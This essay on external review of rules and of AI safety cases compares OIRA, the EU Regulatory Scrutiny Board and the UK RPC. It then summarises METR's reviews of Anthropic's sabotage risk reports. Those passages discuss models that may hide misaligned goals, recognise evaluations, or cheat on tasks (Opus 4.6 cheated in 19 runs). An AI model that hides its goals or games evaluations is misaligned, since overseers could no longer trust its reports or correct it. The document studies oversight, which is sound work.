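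*A Place for Agency Expertise*, an essay on White House review of science-based rules, describes something similar. In several cases OIRA suggested dozens of detailed changes, including to the technical explanations that supported a rule. Most of these suggestions left no public trace, and OIRA almost never gave evidence for them. Some may have corrected real mistakes, but outside scientists had often already reviewed the agency's work, and nobody asked them to review the new version.

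Even a public decision can be hard to interpret. In 2011 President Obama told Sunstein to return the draft ozone standard to the EPA. The *New York Times* linked the decision to Obama's re-election campaign, while Sunstein insists that the President decided on the merits. The office that checks the analysis also delivers the President's decisions, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

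### Business access to the RSB

The RSB avoids this conflict by judging only the analysis, but lobbyists still have reason to approach it because a negative opinion can delay a law. The best-documented dispute concerns an EU proposal to make large companies prevent human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations abroad. The RSB gave the proposal's impact assessment two negative opinions. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, blames these opinions for weakening the proposal and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

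The complaint describes letters from Danish and Swedish business federations criticizing the planned law. The Board's rules forbid its members to discuss individual proposals with the parties concerned. The chair nevertheless replied to the Danish federation in November 2021 that several of the federation's concerns would form an "important element of scrutiny". After the second negative opinion, the federation announced that it had drawn the Board's attention to failings in the Commission's work.

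In 2020, a French business group, AFEP, had asked for a meeting about the same proposal. The chair offered a general presentation on the Board's work instead, but AFEP later told the news site Mediapart that several participants had brought up the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 24 meetings between the Board's chairs and lobbyists since 2015. At most two were with organizations likely to be critical of the Commission's approach to impact analysis.

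The European Commission replied that the Board never seeks such meetings, checks that visitors are on the EU's lobbying register, and tells them it cannot discuss individual proposals. Since late 2021 the Board's secretariat has answered unsolicited letters with a standard text. The Commission concluded that there were "no loopholes". Sunstein defended OIRA's open door in a similar way. Both bodies say they treat everyone who asks alike, but most who ask represent business.

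The European Ombudsman inspected the correspondence and found no objective evidence of undue influence on the Board's members (*Decision on the composition of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, 2024). But the inquiry did not assess how the Board had handled individual proposals, so it did not settle whether the letters affected the Board's opinions. The Ombudsman was not convinced that members had to meet individual lobbyists to explain their work, and told the Commission that they should avoid such meetings. Lobbyists could use them to build relationships without mentioning any proposal, and the public might reasonably doubt the Board's independence.

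The complaint also said that none of the members had a background in social or environmental policy, although the Commission had promised in 2015 that the Board would cover both. The Commission answered that members check the method and leave the subject matter to the departments. The European Ombudsman accepted that members need not be specialists, but asked the Commission to keep its promise about the membership and publish its selection criteria. This seems sensible, since reviewers' backgrounds affect which omissions they notice. An economist may spot a missing estimate of costs to business but overlook weak evidence about child labor.

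### What the logs and drafts miss

Even a complete comparison of drafts can't prove capture. When manufacturers told the Department of Energy that it had left out the cost of refrigerator repairs, they were serving their own interests, but they were also right. The RSB might have found the same faults in the due diligence assessment if no company had written to it. Congress's auditors compared OIRA's recommendations with those of outside parties for 11 rules and found some similarity in seven, but did not conclude that the outsiders had caused the changes.

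The amount of changed text can also be misleading. The average lobbied rule was about 49,000 words long, so changing an exposure limit from 10 to 50 would barely affect the score, though it might matter more than everything else in the rule. Haeder and Yackee tried to allow for this by grading the importance of each change by hand, and their results stayed the same. They did not determine who benefited from the changes.

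OIRA's log leaves out a good deal of lobbying. Before an agency submits a rule, OIRA usually refuses to meet outsiders, but they can still talk to the agency and other White House offices. Sunstein says such meetings are common. Even for logged meetings, OIRA does not summarize what people said. An entry might show that six refinery lobbyists came on June 4, but not whether they brought new cost data or warned of a campaign against the President. Changes an agency makes during informal review are also missing, because they are already in the draft it submits.

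For these reasons, Haeder and Yackee treat their results as a lower bound on lobbyists' influence. That is correct only if lobbying caused the changes they measured. If contested rules would have changed just as much anyway, their estimates overstate lobbyists' influence at this stage of review, however much lobbying happened earlier.

### Keeping a safety-case board independent

A board reviewing AI safety cases would lack the main protection that Livermore and Revesz see in OIRA. It would deal with the same few companies every year, and many of its experts would come from a field where those companies are major employers. Epistemic capture would be a particular danger, because reviewers would learn much of what they know about a model from its developer. After a few months, a two-day trial of the chatbot might seem adequate to them only because every company runs one.

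A compulsory levy on all large developers should fund the board. It should be fixed several years in advance and collected by an office with no part in the reviews, so that a company could not choose a cheaper reviewer or punish the board for an unfavorable opinion. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who displeases a developer can still lose next year's contract. Because so few companies would pay the levy, the board would also need a reserve in case one of them left the market or challenged the levy in court.

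Developers should have no say in appointments. A legislature, a scientific academy and a safety regulator could each choose some of the members, so that no one body controlled the board. Members should serve one fixed term, own no shares in AI developers and wait two years before working for one. Some should come from aviation or nuclear safety, where careers do not depend on AI companies. The board should publish its selection criteria and its members' declarations of interest. In an earlier case about the RSB, the European Ombudsman noted that EU bodies often make similar declarations public.

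The contact log should cover every conversation and message about a case, including those before submission and those with investors, officials and rival developers. Rivals have an interest in delaying a competitor's model. Each entry should name the people involved and summarize what they asked for and what evidence they gave. The board could withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but should publish the rest with its opinion.

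Agreeing to meet anyone who asks would not be enough, because the developer would ask far more often than anyone else. For each case, the board should pay at least one outside critic to look for defeaters. It should also have one reviewer read the case and write down objections before meeting the company. If that reviewer objects that a two-day trial can't support a claim about patient attackers, and the board drops the objection after three meetings with the developer, the board should have to record why. If the board also kept every draft of its opinion, researchers could compare the drafts with the contact log, much as Haeder and Yackee did, and could also see the reason for each change.

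The board should judge only whether the argument supports the safety claim. Whoever has the power to decide on release should judge whether the model's benefits or competition with other countries justify releasing it despite an open defeater. That person should be able to disagree publicly with the board's opinion, but not edit it. Board staff who advised a company on its draft should not vote on the finished case.

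Outsiders should also be able to petition the board about a model that has no safety case, or about an accepted case that new evidence has undermined. If a university group found that amateurs did much better after two months with the chatbot, the board would have to reopen the case or explain in writing why the finding did not matter.

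## Case histories: how review is avoided, overridden and rewritten

Pass rates, review times and meeting logs mostly describe documents that reached a reviewer. A government body that dislikes review can keep a decision away from the reviewer, proceed despite a bad verdict or, if it has the authority, change the reviewer's rules. Statistics capture little of this, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

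### How agencies can avoid OIRA

Jennifer Nou, a legal scholar who had worked at OIRA, explains how agencies avoid review in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013). The White House has too few people to examine everything agencies do, so an agency that expects the President to dislike a policy can protect it by making it harder to examine or reverse. It may do this even if the policy then works less well.

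If the EPA wanted power plants to stop killing fish when they draw in cooling water, it could write a rule requiring screens on the intakes. The rule would bind every plant, but the agency would probably have to write an impact analysis and send it to OIRA with the rule. The agency could instead publish guidance recommending screens. OIRA might look at the guidance, but plants could ignore it. Or the agency could require screens one plant at a time as it issues permits, which OIRA does not review. National policy would then change slowly, but the White House would have no regular opportunity to stop it.

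An agency can avoid OIRA review of a rule by classifying it as not significant. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture gave that classification to a rule requiring its contractors to certify that they and their suppliers obeyed all applicable labor laws. A contractor whose certificate was wrong could be liable for making a false claim. OIRA did not review the rule, which was due to take effect without the usual public comment unless somebody objected. Business groups objected strongly. Nou sees a plausible argument that the rule was novel enough to need review, but she does not accuse the department of bad faith.

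Agencies can also split rules. An agency could turn a $150 million rule into two rules of $75 million each, both below the $100 million threshold for a full impact analysis. Nou cites two former OIRA officials who reported that agencies did this. An agency might also stay under the threshold by relying on studies that predict small effects.

Agencies can also weaken a review without avoiding it, by writing obscurely. One EPA official admitted that the agency had written many rules this way to get them past the White House. Reviewers who spend most of their 90 days working out what an analysis means have less time to dispute it. Obscure writing can backfire, though, because it may make reviewers suspect that the underlying work is poor.

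Mendelson and Wiener, in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (2014), list twelve tactics agencies can use to avoid OIRA review, but doubt that the best-known ones work well. An agency that splits a rule has to prepare several proposals, and any company that dislikes them can alert OIRA, which has the final say on which rules are significant enough to review. OIRA also deals with the same agencies repeatedly, so if it catches one avoiding review, it can demand more information about that agency's next rules. For a time the EPA agreed to submit rules with effects above $25 million, partly because OIRA wanted to deter splitting.

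Mendelson and Wiener think agencies are more likely to avoid OIRA review through enforcement cases and legal settlements, which OIRA has more trouble detecting. For example, an agency might settle a lawsuit by promising to issue a certain rule by a fixed date. By the time OIRA saw the rule, the agency would already be committed to it. They say this conjecture still needs testing.

A document can also go through review without a cost-benefit analysis, the most demanding part of the process. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services used guidance to set out which medical services counted as "essential health benefits" under the Affordable Care Act. OIRA reviewed and cleared the guidance, but the department did not have to write the cost-benefit analysis required for a rule of the same importance, and several senators complained.

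### Do closely watched agencies write fewer large rules?

If agencies split rules to avoid OIRA, the ones it watches most closely should start fewer rules above the $100 million threshold and more below it. Acs and Cameron, in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (2013), looked for this pattern in 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions from 1995 to 2010.

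The main difficulty is that the president who directs OIRA also appoints the agency heads. If the EPA started fewer rules under George W. Bush, the cause could be OIRA or Bush's appointees at the EPA. The commissions made it possible to separate the two explanations, because presidents appointed their members but OIRA did not review their rules. Acs and Cameron first estimated what share of each agency's important rules OIRA would review, based on whether the agency was subject to review and which party held the White House and Congress. They then tested whether this share was related to the number of rules the agency started, allowing for how many it had written in the past.

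Acs and Cameron found no clear drop in large rules at closely watched agencies. The estimate was negative but smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. These agencies did start more small rules, with an estimate about twice its standard error. This increase fits half of the expected pattern, but the result is fragile. When they left out either rules with legal deadlines or the agencies that write the most rules, the estimate was only slightly larger than its standard error.

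The study is decent evidence against widespread splitting, but it could have missed occasional cases. The average agency started only about two large rules in each two-year Congress, so a modest drop would be hard to detect. The method also assumes that presidents influence commissions through appointments as much as they influence departments, which is doubtful because commissioners serve fixed terms. The data cover only rules, so an agency that switched to permits or settlements would look as if it had just written fewer rules. Researchers will struggle to repeat the comparison with recent data, because the 2025 executive order put the commissions under OIRA review too.

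### The EU overrules its reviewer, then changes the rules

American agencies that want to avoid review have to get around a reviewer that answers to the President. The European Commission runs its own reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (RSB), so it can overrule the Board or change its powers, and it did both between 2022 and 2026.

The Board gave two negative opinions on the impact assessment for the corporate due diligence law, which business federations had written to the Board about. Bruegel summarizes the Board's criticisms of this law and a related law on sustainability reporting together. The Board thought the case for legislating was weak and found too little analysis of small firms and of alternatives to legislation. It also objected that the laws used different size thresholds for companies. The Commission proposed the due diligence law anyway in 2022, and it was law by 2024.

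In February 2025 the Commission reopened both laws in its first simplification package and postponed parts of the due diligence law by a year. Alberto Alemanno, a scholar of EU law, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Commission substantially altered the scope of both laws while calling the changes simplification.

Some of the changes match the Board's warnings. In the reporting law, for instance, the Commission moved to exempt smaller companies, align the size threshold with the due diligence law and simplify the reporting standard, and Bruegel notes that the Board had raised all three issues. But the Commission's priorities had also shifted toward competitiveness, and businesses were demanding relief. The retreat shows that the objections had lasting political support, not that the original law would have done more harm than good. The Commission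 did not write an impact assessment for the retreat either.

The same was true of the other simplification packages of 2025, which ranged from farming to defense and chemicals. The Commission cited urgency and political importance as its reasons. It expects its simplification proposals to save businesses and public bodies at least €15 billion a year once they become law. The Board reviews impact assessments, so it presumably never checked most of that figure.

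In November 2025 the European Ombudsman reported on complaints about three packages of proposals. According to Alemanno, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly justified its claims of urgency, had consulted too narrowly and had skipped mandatory checks against climate goals. The Ombudsman called the handling of the first package maladministration, a failure to meet the standards expected of a public body. In February 2026 the Commission admitted failures of transparency but declined to withdraw or revise the proposals.

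On 28 April 2026 the European Commission changed the system. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) sets out different treatment for different kinds of proposal.

| Kind of proposal | Analysis | What the RSB issues |
|---|---|---|
| Major new law or major revision | Full impact assessment | Opinion with a verdict |
| "Targeted initiative" | Lighter impact assessment | Recommendations without a verdict |
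| Urgent proposal with significant expected effects | Impact assessment where feasible | Recommendations without a verdict |
| Exceptionally urgent proposal | Staff document, at the latest three months after the Commission adopts the proposal | Nothing, if the responsible commissioner waives review |

A targeted initiative tries to make an existing law work better without significantly changing the law's aims. To decide whether a proposal is urgent, the Commission will consider crises, legal deadlines and the likely harm from waiting, but also any "political context creating a need for urgent action".

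The Commission argues that the change will produce more scrutiny. It says that geopolitical and economic pressure forced it to act quickly in its first year, and that lighter requirements will let it analyze proposals that would otherwise have had no impact assessment. The Board will therefore see documents it does not see now. In response to the Ombudsman, the Commission says it is writing down its criteria for urgency and recording every exemption in the text that accompanies the proposal.

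Alemanno objects that the Commission decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and that the Board cannot challenge its choice. The Commission could weaken the review of a major change by describing the change as an improvement to an existing law. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, makes a similar complaint in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026). It considers the term "political context" so vague that the Commission could skip the normal procedure whenever political pressure rises.

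Whether the reform strengthens review depends on what would have happened to each proposal without it. A light impact assessment would be an improvement for a package like those of 2025, which had none. But if the Commission relabels an ordinary revision as targeted, that revision would lose the verdict it would otherwise have received. The Commission could settle much of the argument by publishing which category it chose for each proposal and why.

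Losing the verdict matters even if few proposals were ever blocked. Britain's RPC cannot block anything, but departments usually revise an analysis after the RPC warns them of a red rating, perhaps partly because the rating would be public and easy to understand. A list of recommendations puts less pressure on them.

### An opinion without a verdict

An early example is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion of 4 May 2026 on a package of changes to EU company taxation. The department submitted its draft on 8 April, when the Board could still give a negative opinion. On 28 April, the day before the Board met, the Commission's president decided that the Board's opinion on this package would carry no verdict.

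The Board wrote in its opinion that the analysis needed "substantial improvements". For some measures, the department had not analyzed the problem it wanted to solve. It had not justified its choice of options or shown how it would maintain high tax standards, one of the package's stated aims. The Board also wanted more evidence on costs and savings, including the effect on tax revenue.

The department had not justified some of the assumptions behind its estimates. For example, it assumed that a measure on research spending would cut companies' costs of complying with corporate tax by 0.5%. If companies spend €10 billion a year on compliance, a 0.5% cut would save them €50 million, but a 0.1% cut would save only €10 million. The Board asked the department to justify such assumptions and, where appropriate, show how the results would change under different ones.

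The Board also wanted the department to make clear that the research measure was new and did not amend existing EU rules. This counts against the idea that simplification packages only adjust existing law. The Board gave no verdict because the package was an "omnibus", a single proposal that amends several laws. The opinion does not mention the test for targeted initiatives, which the research measure might have failed.

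These criticisms would fit a negative opinion, but nobody outside the Board can be sure it would have given one. A casual reader could take the label "Not qualified" to mean that the analysis had failed, while an accountant might think it had passed, because auditors call a clean opinion "unqualified".

The Board told the department to revise the analysis before formally consulting the rest of the Commission. The department did not have to send the new version back to the Board, as it would have after a negative opinion. It may still have made every change the Board asked for, but checking this would mean comparing the draft of 8 April with the published analysis, point by point. The Board is the obvious body to do that.

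The timing is a separate problem, because changing the possible verdicts while a case is pending invites suspicion, even though the president's decision may have had nothing to do with this analysis and the Board had probably read most of the draft by then. The Commission could have avoided that suspicion by applying the new rule only to later submissions.

### What red ratings achieved in Britain

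The Regulatory Policy Committee describes its ratings as "advisory". Two recent red ratings show what that means in practice.

The first concerned the Employment Rights Bill, for which the government had written a summary assessment and 23 analyses of individual measures. In its November 2024 opinion, *Employment Rights Bill*, the Regulatory Policy Committee found eight of the 23 not fit for purpose. Six of those covered measures that the government itself placed in the highest-impact group. The committee also wanted an estimate of the bill's overall effect on jobs, wages and output, including how much of the cost employers would pass on to workers.

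Ministers went ahead with the bill, and in January 2026, after it had become law, the Department for Business and Trade published an updated analysis. It included economic modeling of the overall effects, more evidence for why the government needed to act and a fuller plan for monitoring the results. The committee says the new material seeks to respond to its criticisms, so the red rating probably improved the analysis, but too late to inform Parliament's votes on the bill. The committee did not review the new version, and the government's rules do not require it to.

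The second case was the Future Homes Standard, which sets energy rules for new houses in England. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) reports the housing ministry's estimate that the standard would cost businesses £709 million a year and bring society a net benefit of £11.3 billion over its lifetime. The committee rated the ministry's analysis red on 16 February 2026. The government put the regulations before Parliament on 24 March, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, and the committee published its rating the next day.

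The ministry had known about the rating for five weeks by then. The public learned of it only after the government had acted, because the committee normally waits for a department to publish its assessment before releasing the rating. A department can therefore influence when the public learns of a bad rating. With the Employment Rights Bill, the public at least learned of it while Parliament was still considering the measure.

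There is also little sign that red ratings made the housing ministry more careful. On 17 February the Regulatory Policy Committee gave a red rating to the ministry's analysis of a quality standard for rented homes. In June the ministry submitted an analysis of its Social Housing Bill, and the committee found that analysis unfit too. Different teams may have written these analyses, and some of the work may have begun before the February ratings, so the failures are only weak evidence that the ministry ignored criticism.

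The analysis of the steel bill came after it had become law. On 12 April 2025 Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed emergency powers to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running, taking the bill through every stage in one day. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) attributes the lack of an impact assessment at the time to the government's urgent need to keep the furnaces going.

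That explains why nobody wrote an analysis in April, but not why the department took until 3 November to submit one. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated it green in December, and the department published it in January 2026, nine months after the law took effect. A late analysis can still help officials decide how to use the powers or whether to keep them, but it comes too late to inform the choice between the original options. The officials who write it also have an obvious reason to find that the government chose well. In a table of verdicts, this green rating looks the same as one given before a decision. The Commission's three-month limit for exceptionally urgent proposals is a sensible improvement if it is enforced.

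### The limits of chosen cases

Mendelson and Wiener warn that stories of avoidance may be rare exceptions or the visible part of a much larger problem. These stories are often about attempts that failed, because avoidance that nobody notices is never reported. In 1993, for example, OIRA's head learned from the *Washington Post* about labeling rules for meat and poultry that OIRA had never received. She called the agency, which then submitted them.

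The British cases have the opposite bias and, studied alone, make the committee look weaker than it is. Most departments that receive a private warning revise their analysis and pass, so a published red rating usually means that the warning failed. The European cases attracted attention because they were politically important, and routine proposals may go more smoothly.

Cases like these are better evidence of what the rules allow than of how often such things happen. The Commission's decision of 28 April establishes that a body can change its reviewer's powers while a document is under review. Anyone designing a new review system should assume that somebody will eventually try this.

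### The same moves in AI development

AI developers can avoid, override or rewrite a review more easily than government departments can, because developers still largely decide when to write a safety case and who may read it.

If developers have to submit a safety case for each new model, the definition of "new" determines which models are reviewed. The EU's code of practice already lets a company skip outside evaluators when a model is similar enough to one that is known to be safe. Suppose the chatbot that passed review raised volunteers' success rate in the pathogen trial by 2 percentage points compared with using the internet alone, and each of five later updates adds another 3 points. Every update looks much like the one before, but the fifth gives volunteers an advantage of 17 points. This can happen even if nobody at the company is trying to avoid review.

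A reviewer could catch it by comparing each update with the last version it reviewed. It would need to be told about every update, including those the company considers minor. OIRA has a similar power over agencies' planned rules. The RSB has no such say over which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and a reviewer of AI models in the same position would have to trust the developer's labels.

Review tied to a model's release can also come too late. A company may let its own staff and software use a model for months before customers get it. During that time the filters may be off, and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. A safety case for the public website does not cover an employee who asks the unfiltered version about pathogens. Once the company has built products around the model, reviewers are judging the reasons for a decision that has already taken effect,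 much as the RPC was with the steel bill.

It would help to trigger review earlier, such as when anyone outside the team that tests the model first uses it. There would have to be exceptions, for instance when a company needs a new model immediately to repair a dangerous security flaw. The company could then use the model only for that repair and submit the safety case by a fixed date, which the British government did not have to do for steel.

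Developers can also change their own rules. New York's law lets the state penalize a company that breaks its published safety framework, so a company that expects to break it has a reason to amend it first. For example, a framework might require outside review if the chatbot raises success in the pathogen trial by more than 10 points. If the trial shows a 13-point rise, the company could then move the threshold to 15. It may have a good reason, such as new evidence that the stand-in task is much easier than the real one, but outsiders would find that hard to believe when the change came just after an inconvenient result.

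The company could avoid this by applying the threshold that was in force when the trial began and saving the new one for its next model. This would require one extra review, which is a small burden if the new threshold is better.

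## Published reviews of AI developers' safety cases and risk reports

Only a few outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments have appeared so far. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has since reviewed several more of the company's reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

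The table covers the four reviews with the most detailed public accounts.

| | Anthropic: pilot sabotage report | Anthropic: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Anthropic: section on automated research | DeepMind: scheming safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review published | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Who started it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The reviewers |
| What reviewers saw | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Extra document on the evidence, plus material from the March review | Public documents and a clarification of the main claim |
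| Time and staff | August 20 to October 26; a small team | February 11 to March 4; a small team | March 6 to April 27; a small team | Three months; six people, about four person-months in all |
| Verdict | Risk is low | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish it | Important gaps if the case is meant to justify deployment |
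| Model already in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument covered nine ways this might happen and rested on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

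METR began by sending Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected the argument to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one, and why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that METR knew about any special tools that made the model more capable. For the chatbot that might help an amateur make a pathogen, a similar checklist could include the assumption that the version in the trial was as capable as the one on the website.

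The checklist led to the most valuable correction in the review. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic relied partly on reading that reasoning, which is less trustworthy if training has shaped how it looks. A scorer working only from the document would have had little reason to question the original answer.

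The reviewers also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let the reviewers contact them and other employees privately. The reviewers had completed one interview by the time of publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check, but the method is good because it doesn't depend on the people who wrote the report. The reviewers could not directly verify some other evidence, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, it had used to train the newer model.

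METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether the reviewers agreed with it. It called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it created meaningful doubt about a claim but the main conclusion still held, and critical if it probably changed that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor, three significant and no critical issues. These counts are not directly comparable, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had also fixed problems that the reviewers raised informally.

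The reviewers agreed that the risk was low. Their main objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss misaligned behavior that took little reasoning to carry out, which they thought possible but unlikely. They also asked the company to state more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion and reviewers would know where to look for defeaters.

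### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

For its next review, METR published its judgment of both the first submission and the revision, which regulatory reviewers rarely do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the report on Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic submitted it on February 11, 2026, and an updated review assesses the March 3 revision. METR (2026) recommends the original review to readers because it covers the report as first received.

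Anthropic got METR's draft review on February 25 and sent back a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues, along with one that private correspondence had already settled. But it improved its rating of only one of the 15 claims, moving from "mostly agreed" to agreed that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

Most of the removed issues concerned reasoning that Anthropic had left out or stated too loosely. In two of them, the reviewers' only complaint was that the report did not explain why a sentence was true. A company can fix such faults in six days by rewriting, but the objections that called for new experiments remained in March.

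One major objection was that the model might recognize Anthropic's tests as tests. The company relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and good behavior in a scenario the model recognizes is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. METR's own testing also gave it reason for doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had used different equipment and detection methods for the two. The other major objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

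The reviewers ended up uncertain about one of the report's four central claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. They still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but acknowledged that they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Counting that experience as evidence was reasonable, but reviewers asked for an opinion before release would not have had it.

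Reviewers dropped or softened some objections for reasons that readers can't check. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded seeking power. METR at first considered the report's account of the scan inadequate. Anthropic then privately shared more results, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that staff had looked over those tasks. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

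In another exchange, Anthropic told the reviewers that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably scored lower on a worrying ability than the company had reported. The reviewers became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect errors in the other experiments. That seems right, because even an error that exaggerates a danger is one that nobody caught before publication.

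### The survey of 16 employees

The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), focused mainly on the survey. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to rule out much. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its employees' judgment of whether the model, with modest improvements to its surrounding tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

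The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" from all 16 would have been compatible with a large risk.

Five of the 16 had first chosen something else. Three said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so an employee who had misread the question and ticked "unlikely" would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

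The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They read at the start that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached one of the company's safety levels, and its most important table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge these capabilities well, because it had found in its own randomized trials that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work.

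The argument would have had gaps even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, but did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated first. It also focused on full automation, although progress could still speed up greatly if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis and people only chose the direction. In that case, every employee could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher.

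METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". It agreed largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

A body like the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which judges only the analysis, might well have given this section a negative opinion. The advantage of METR's way of reporting is that readers learn both that the conclusion is probably right and that the document is a poor reason to believe it. The second point is the one that matters for the next model, and a headline reporting only that the reviewer "agreed with Anthropic" would omit it.

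METR also published two versions of this review. In the executive summary of the original, METR (2026) reported another significant issue. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. In the original, METR also made a minor complaint that the report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the tools.

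METR dropped both issues from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them, so it gave credit for changes the company had not yet published. The verdict stayed the same because the survey would still be weak even if Anthropic described it accurately.

METR had missed the miscount two months earlier. In its March review, it criticized Anthropic for overstating the survey but also wrote that all five employees had changed their answers. The error emerged only when the reviewers examined the survey in detail and asked more about the follow-ups. This is a good reason for reviewers to ask for the original responses, and it suggests that they should sometimes recheck evidence they have already accepted.

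By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report section nor the review covered.

### Checking an argument or building one

In these three reviews, METR mainly checked Anthropic's argument. It started from the dangers and claims Anthropic had chosen and asked whether the evidence supported those claims. In an independent assessment, the reviewers decide which dangers matter, gather their own evidence and reach their own conclusion. For example, a reviewer checking the chatbot's safety case would ask whether a two-day trial supports the claim about amateurs, while a reviewer doing an independent assessment might decide that people with a little laboratory training are the bigger worry and run a trial with them.

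Checking a developer's argument takes less work and shows the developer exactly which step is weak. But reviewers who follow the developer's outline may overlook what it leaves out. METR took some precautions against this by assessing whether low risk on every listed pathway implied low overall risk. It also pointed out that the Opus 4.6 report should have stated the further assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards.

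METR has also done independent work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that could not have been found by reading documents alone.

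On November 5, 2026, METR published both a review and an independent assessment of the same subject, which makes it easy to see how the two differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked what the company had written in August about its models as of July 15. The reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

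METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution, though with wide uncertainty.

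The review's judgment was about models from nearly four months earlier, while the independent assessment described conditions only weeks old. Even if a company and its reviewer agree completely about conditions in July, the public can still be badly informed in November. Comparisons with the May review are also difficult because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

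### Redactions and the right to publish

Anthropic has to leave some material out of its public reports because it could help someone misuse a model or benefit competitors. For the pilot, it let METR see both the redacted and unredacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. The reviewers considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had fairly weighed those reasons against the public's interest in knowing, and whether the removed text affected any of their disagreements.

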